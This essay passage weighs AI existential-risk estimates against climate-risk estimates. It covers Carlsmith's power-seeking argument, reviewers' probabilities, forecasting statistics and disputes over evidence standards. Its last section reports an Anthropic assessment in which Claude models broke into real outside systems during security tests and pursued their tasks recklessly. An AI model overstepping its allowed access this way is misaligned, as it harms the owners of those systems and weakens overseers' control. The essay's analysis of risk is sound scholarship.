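Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

AI has advanced far enough since 2021 to make the first two premises much more likely. Setting both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9%, so progress by itself can roughly double the original estimate. A much higher estimate requires higher probabilities for premises 3 to 5, which are about how hard it is to give AI the intended goals and whether people would correct failures before they grew too large. Carlsmith argues at length for his probabilities for these premises, but they are judgements, and he has no evidence comparable to the data on coal reserves and ancient climates that Halstead could use to limit his own guesses.

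Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates both above and below his. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the overall risk above 77%, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 65%. The AI researcher Neel Nanda gave 9%, the philosopher Christian Tarsney 3.5%, and Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, 0.4%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, which is one-fiftieth of Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk from climate change. A commenter on LessWrong ridiculed Thorstad's number and told people to calibrate, and the comment was for a time the top-rated one there.

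The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of nearly four million, partly because the probabilities of the premises are multiplied together. Giving every premise 96% would produce an estimate of 78%, close to Soares's, while giving every premise 8% would produce about 1 in 4 million, close to Thorstad's. Neither reviewer used uniform numbers, but the example shows how disagreements that look manageable at each step can compound. Soares also objected to the format. He thought that splitting an argument into many stages tempts people to assign a moderate probability to each, which lowers the product even when the stages tend to be true or false together.

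Carlsmith published the reviews in full, with most of the reviewers' names and their probabilities for the separate premises. In the thread on *Climate Change & Longtermism*, one commenter mentioned that Open Philanthropy sometimes did this with its long reports, and hoped others would do the same despite the cost. A reader can replace any entry in Carlsmith's table with a reviewer's number and see how the total changes.

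## Are AI risk estimates held to a lower standard?

Carlsmith showed his reasoning and invited criticism of it, but many people who quote a probability of AI catastrophe do neither. Critics inside and outside effective altruism suspect that the movement accepts weaker support for claims about AI than for claims about other dangers.

An early version of this complaint came from the commenter who had counted the technical replies to *Climate Change & Longtermism*, and who was puzzled that longtermists kept devoting so much research to climate. The commenter suspected that if outsiders weren't convinced that AI and engineered pandemics deserved priority, it was because the arguments about those risks were "insufficiently grounded", and that a more sophisticated treatment of climate wouldn't fix this. The commenter still agreed with putting AI first, and thought the case for it was fairly simple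 and would survive most disagreements about climate.

In June 2024, a commenter called Fin argued under *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* that you could reasonably think extinction this century very unlikely just by working through the plausible causes and finding low odds for each. Fin said Halstead had done this for climate and others had done it for nuclear winter, but discussion of AI, and of pandemics engineered with its help, was "more scattered and inconclusive". Other critics on the EA Forum object that people often back up their alarm with a survey of researchers, who gave their numbers without supporting evidence.

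David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, has made the case at greatest length, in a blog series called "Exaggerating the risks". He first compares Ord's climate estimate with Halstead's, then turns to Carlsmith's argument and later to engineered pandemics. He concludes that risk estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude and sometimes rest on very little evidence. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which the most alarming claims concentrate on the dangers that are hardest to study. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that he admires the movement's evidence-based work on poverty and health but thinks its more speculative claims lack that kind of support.

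The argument these critics suggest has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Close study brought the estimate for climate change down a long way.
2. Nobody has studied the risk from AI as closely.
3. Close study would therefore probably bring the AI estimate down too.

### What brought the climate estimate down

Thorstad has said that he began with climate because it is among the easiest of these risks to study empirically, and because a frequently cited estimate seemed much too high. Since he chose the case partly because the estimate looked inflated, we can't infer from it how often estimates are inflated.

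There are other cases, though. Replying to Fin, Vasco Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² from nuclear winter, 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴ from volcanoes and 2.20 × 10⁻¹⁴ from asteroids and comets. Over a century, his figure for nuclear winter comes to about 1 in 1.7 billion. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, but he was counting every kind of existential catastrophe, whereas Grilo counted only extinction.

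Grilo's numbers are too small to take literally. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his analysis of nuclear winter contains a serious mistake, and that the risk per century is 1 in 10,000 if it does. That possibility alone would contribute 1 in 10 million, about 170 times his estimate. His work is decent evidence that examining the mechanism can lower a broad guess, but it doesn't show how much lower the guess should be.

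The climate estimate also fell partly because people worked to reduce the risk. Halstead credits cleaner technology and stronger policy with making extreme emissions less likely, and calls this a great illustration of what society can do about a problem "if enough people are motivated to solve it". The risk from AI might fall for the same reason, but safety work would then be the cause, and careful reading of the arguments would only show that the risk had fallen.

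### What a closer study of AI could use

Halstead could use a limit on recoverable fossil fuel, a geological record of much hotter periods, and a large scientific literature written by people with no stake in effective altruism. No one has found a comparable limit for AI, such as a ceiling on its abilities that would keep it harmless, and there is no past period in which people lived alongside machines more capable than themselves.

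Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster could convince a sceptic by using either a reference class, meaning the frequency of an event in similar past cases, as car insurers do, or a theory good enough to calculate from. Estimates of asteroid risk use some of both. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to wreck global agriculture. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. They describe the remaining option, personal judgement, as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

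A forecaster might still point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this doesn't help with rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below a floor, *ε*. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor affects only a fraction *ε* of the forecasts. On those, the average penalty under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, is roughly *ε*. The average difference over all forecasts is therefore about *ε*², while the random noise in an average of *N* forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. To detect the difference, you need roughly

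*N* ≈ 1/*ε*⁴

With a floor of 1%, that takes about 100 million forecasts, or about a trillion under another common measure, the Brier score. So nobody could tell from a track record that a forecaster habitually says 1% when the truth is 1 in a million. For the same reason, a good track record gives little support to a forecaster's estimate of 1 in a million.

Much of Halstead's result would fail this test. The limits on warming come from physics and geology, but his best guess for existential catastrophe through war rests largely on judgement. People who cite 1 in 100,000 as the product of rigorous study are often citing the part of his work that is most like an AI risk estimate.

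Climate and AI risk estimates may not measure the same thing. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that you can estimate how bad climate change would get without mitigation. A similar baseline is hard to define for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. An AI estimate therefore includes a guess about how much safety work will happen anyway, and two people can disagree about that even if they agree about everything else. Climate forecasts also include guesses about policy, but researchers can vary the policy and rerun the model.

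Some researchers have also examined the AI arguments closely. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the work as "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. Thorstad (2024), who is more skeptical of the risk, examined theorems that are supposed to show that agents with a wide variety of goals will tend to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he argues that these theorems, including a well-known set by Alexander Turner and colleagues, don't establish the version of this claim that the case for catastrophe needs. He explained the gap in an earlier criticism of Carlsmith. More power would help a toddler or a toad get what it wants, but it doesn't follow that either will try to disempower humanity. A capable planner, unlike a toad, could act on the fact that power would help it, so the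 objection removes a reason for thinking the danger likely but doesn't rule it out.

So far, close reading has pushed some estimates up and others down. A wider range doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 should treat the overall risk as about 1 in 20, because the higher figure accounts for almost all of the average. Narayanan and Kapoor object that scoring rules reward an uncertain forecaster for reporting this average, when the median might better express what the forecaster believes. But the average is the right number to use when making decisions about a catastrophe.

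There is a further problem with predicting which way a study will come out. Anyone who confidently expects good research to lower their estimate should lower it now. Suppose you put the risk at 10% and see an 80% chance that a thorough study would bring you down to 1%. To be consistent, you must think that in the remaining cases it would raise you to 46%:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46% = 10%

If the climate precedent applies to AI at all, it is a reason to hold a somewhat lower estimate of AI risk today. How much lower depends on how closely AI resembles climate change, and the resemblance is weak because AI risk lacks comparable physical limits.

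### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore these probabilities. They think restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, and they favour policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". A reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high, and how anyone so uncertain could be confident that restrictions would backfire. They address the first question in their essay, where they hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, and so set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. I don't know how they would answer the second.

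That is a reasonable principle for deciding who must justify a policy in a democracy, but it doesn't show that an unknown probability is low. A donor choosing between charities restricts nobody's freedom and still has to act on some estimate.

The same dispute arose on the EA Forum in January 2026, when a Finnish researcher posted *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*. The researcher complained that people argue for the imminent arrival of powerful AI with stories, purpose-built models and evidence that bears on some other question, and called existential risk from AI "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence". The researcher was using "evidence" to mean good studies that had survived scrutiny by other researchers. One commenter answered that doing nothing is also a decision with consequences, and that people have to make it with whatever evidence they have. The researcher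 replied that the real alternative to spending money on AI is spending it on something with proven benefits. The commenter agreed that the comparison mattered, but said the option with better evidence isn't always the better choice, since an investment that will return between 0% and 10% can be a better bet than one that will return between 1% and 2%.

Another participant suggested a rule of thumb for such comparisons. If one cause is ten times more certain than another, divide the estimated benefit of the less certain one by 100. The reasoning is that when you choose whichever option has the highest estimate, you tend to choose one whose estimate is too high. A standard correction multiplies each estimate by

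*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

where *τ* is how much the true values vary and *σ* is the typical error in the estimate. When the error is very large, making it ten times larger cuts the result to about a hundredth.

This correction pulls an estimate back towards a starting point, and people disagree about the starting point for AI. Sceptics start from humanity's survival so far. Our species has lasted about 3,000 centuries, and if the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 per century, it would have had only a 5% chance of lasting that long. But none of those centuries contained advanced AI. Others start from the earlier human species that vanished as ours spread, which suggests a much higher risk. A claim is extraordinary if it is far from the starting point, so calling the risk from AI extraordinary assumes an answer to the dispute about where to start.

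The researcher's standard would also exclude much of Halstead's work. He built his model of war for the purpose, no journal reviewed it, and nobody can now replicate it. Rejecting AI estimates on these grounds while relying on his would be an isolated demand for rigour, which means holding one claim to a standard of proof that comparable claims don't have to meet. The commenter who found AI arguments poorly grounded had also questioned how Halstead's reviewers were chosen, but conceded that this was "an isolated demand for rigor", since very few EA research organisations had a formal review process.

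The published reviews of Carlsmith's AI risk estimate were more open than any review of the climate report, so the charge of a lower standard doesn't fit every AI estimate. It better fits some habits of the effective altruism movement. A commenter on the January post, who had experience in both academia and effective altruism, saw barely any follow-up by other researchers to influential measurements of AI progress. Another thought the movement had an incentive to spread stories of doom because they attract recruits. These are reasons to check the AI arguments more carefully, though such an incentive doesn't make them false.

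### Cutting both estimates equally

Even without a better AI estimate, we can ask how wrong the existing ones would have to be to change the order of the two risks. Halstead's figure for climate is 100 times lower than Ord's. Applying the same cut to Ord's figure for AI gives

1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000

which is still 100 times Halstead's figure for climate.

Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as climate change, and dividing both figures by the same number doesn't change that ratio. For AI risk to fall to Halstead's climate figure, Ord's AI estimate would have to be 10,000 times too high. So a critic who shows that AI estimates are as inflated as the old climate estimate was has not shown that climate is the greater existential risk.

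The result is less secure if Halstead's figure is too low. With a climate risk of 1 in 10,000, the reduced AI figure is only ten times higher, and at his upper limit of 1 in 1,000 the two risks are equal. Thorstad's estimate for AI puts AI risk below climate risk.

Dividing the AI estimate by 100 only tests whether the ranking would hold if that estimate were exaggerated a hundredfold. The result, 1 in 1,000, is not an estimate of the risk from AI. The factor of 100 came from facts about coal, carbon dioxide and war, which have no bearing on whether an AI system will pursue the goals its developers intended.

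### What failures in AI systems could show

The case for AI risk now has some observations behind it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

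How far such incidents should move an estimate depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose they are twice as likely. Someone who started at 1 in 10 should then move to about 18%, and someone who started at 1 in 1,000 should move to about 1 in 500. They would still disagree by a factor of about 90.
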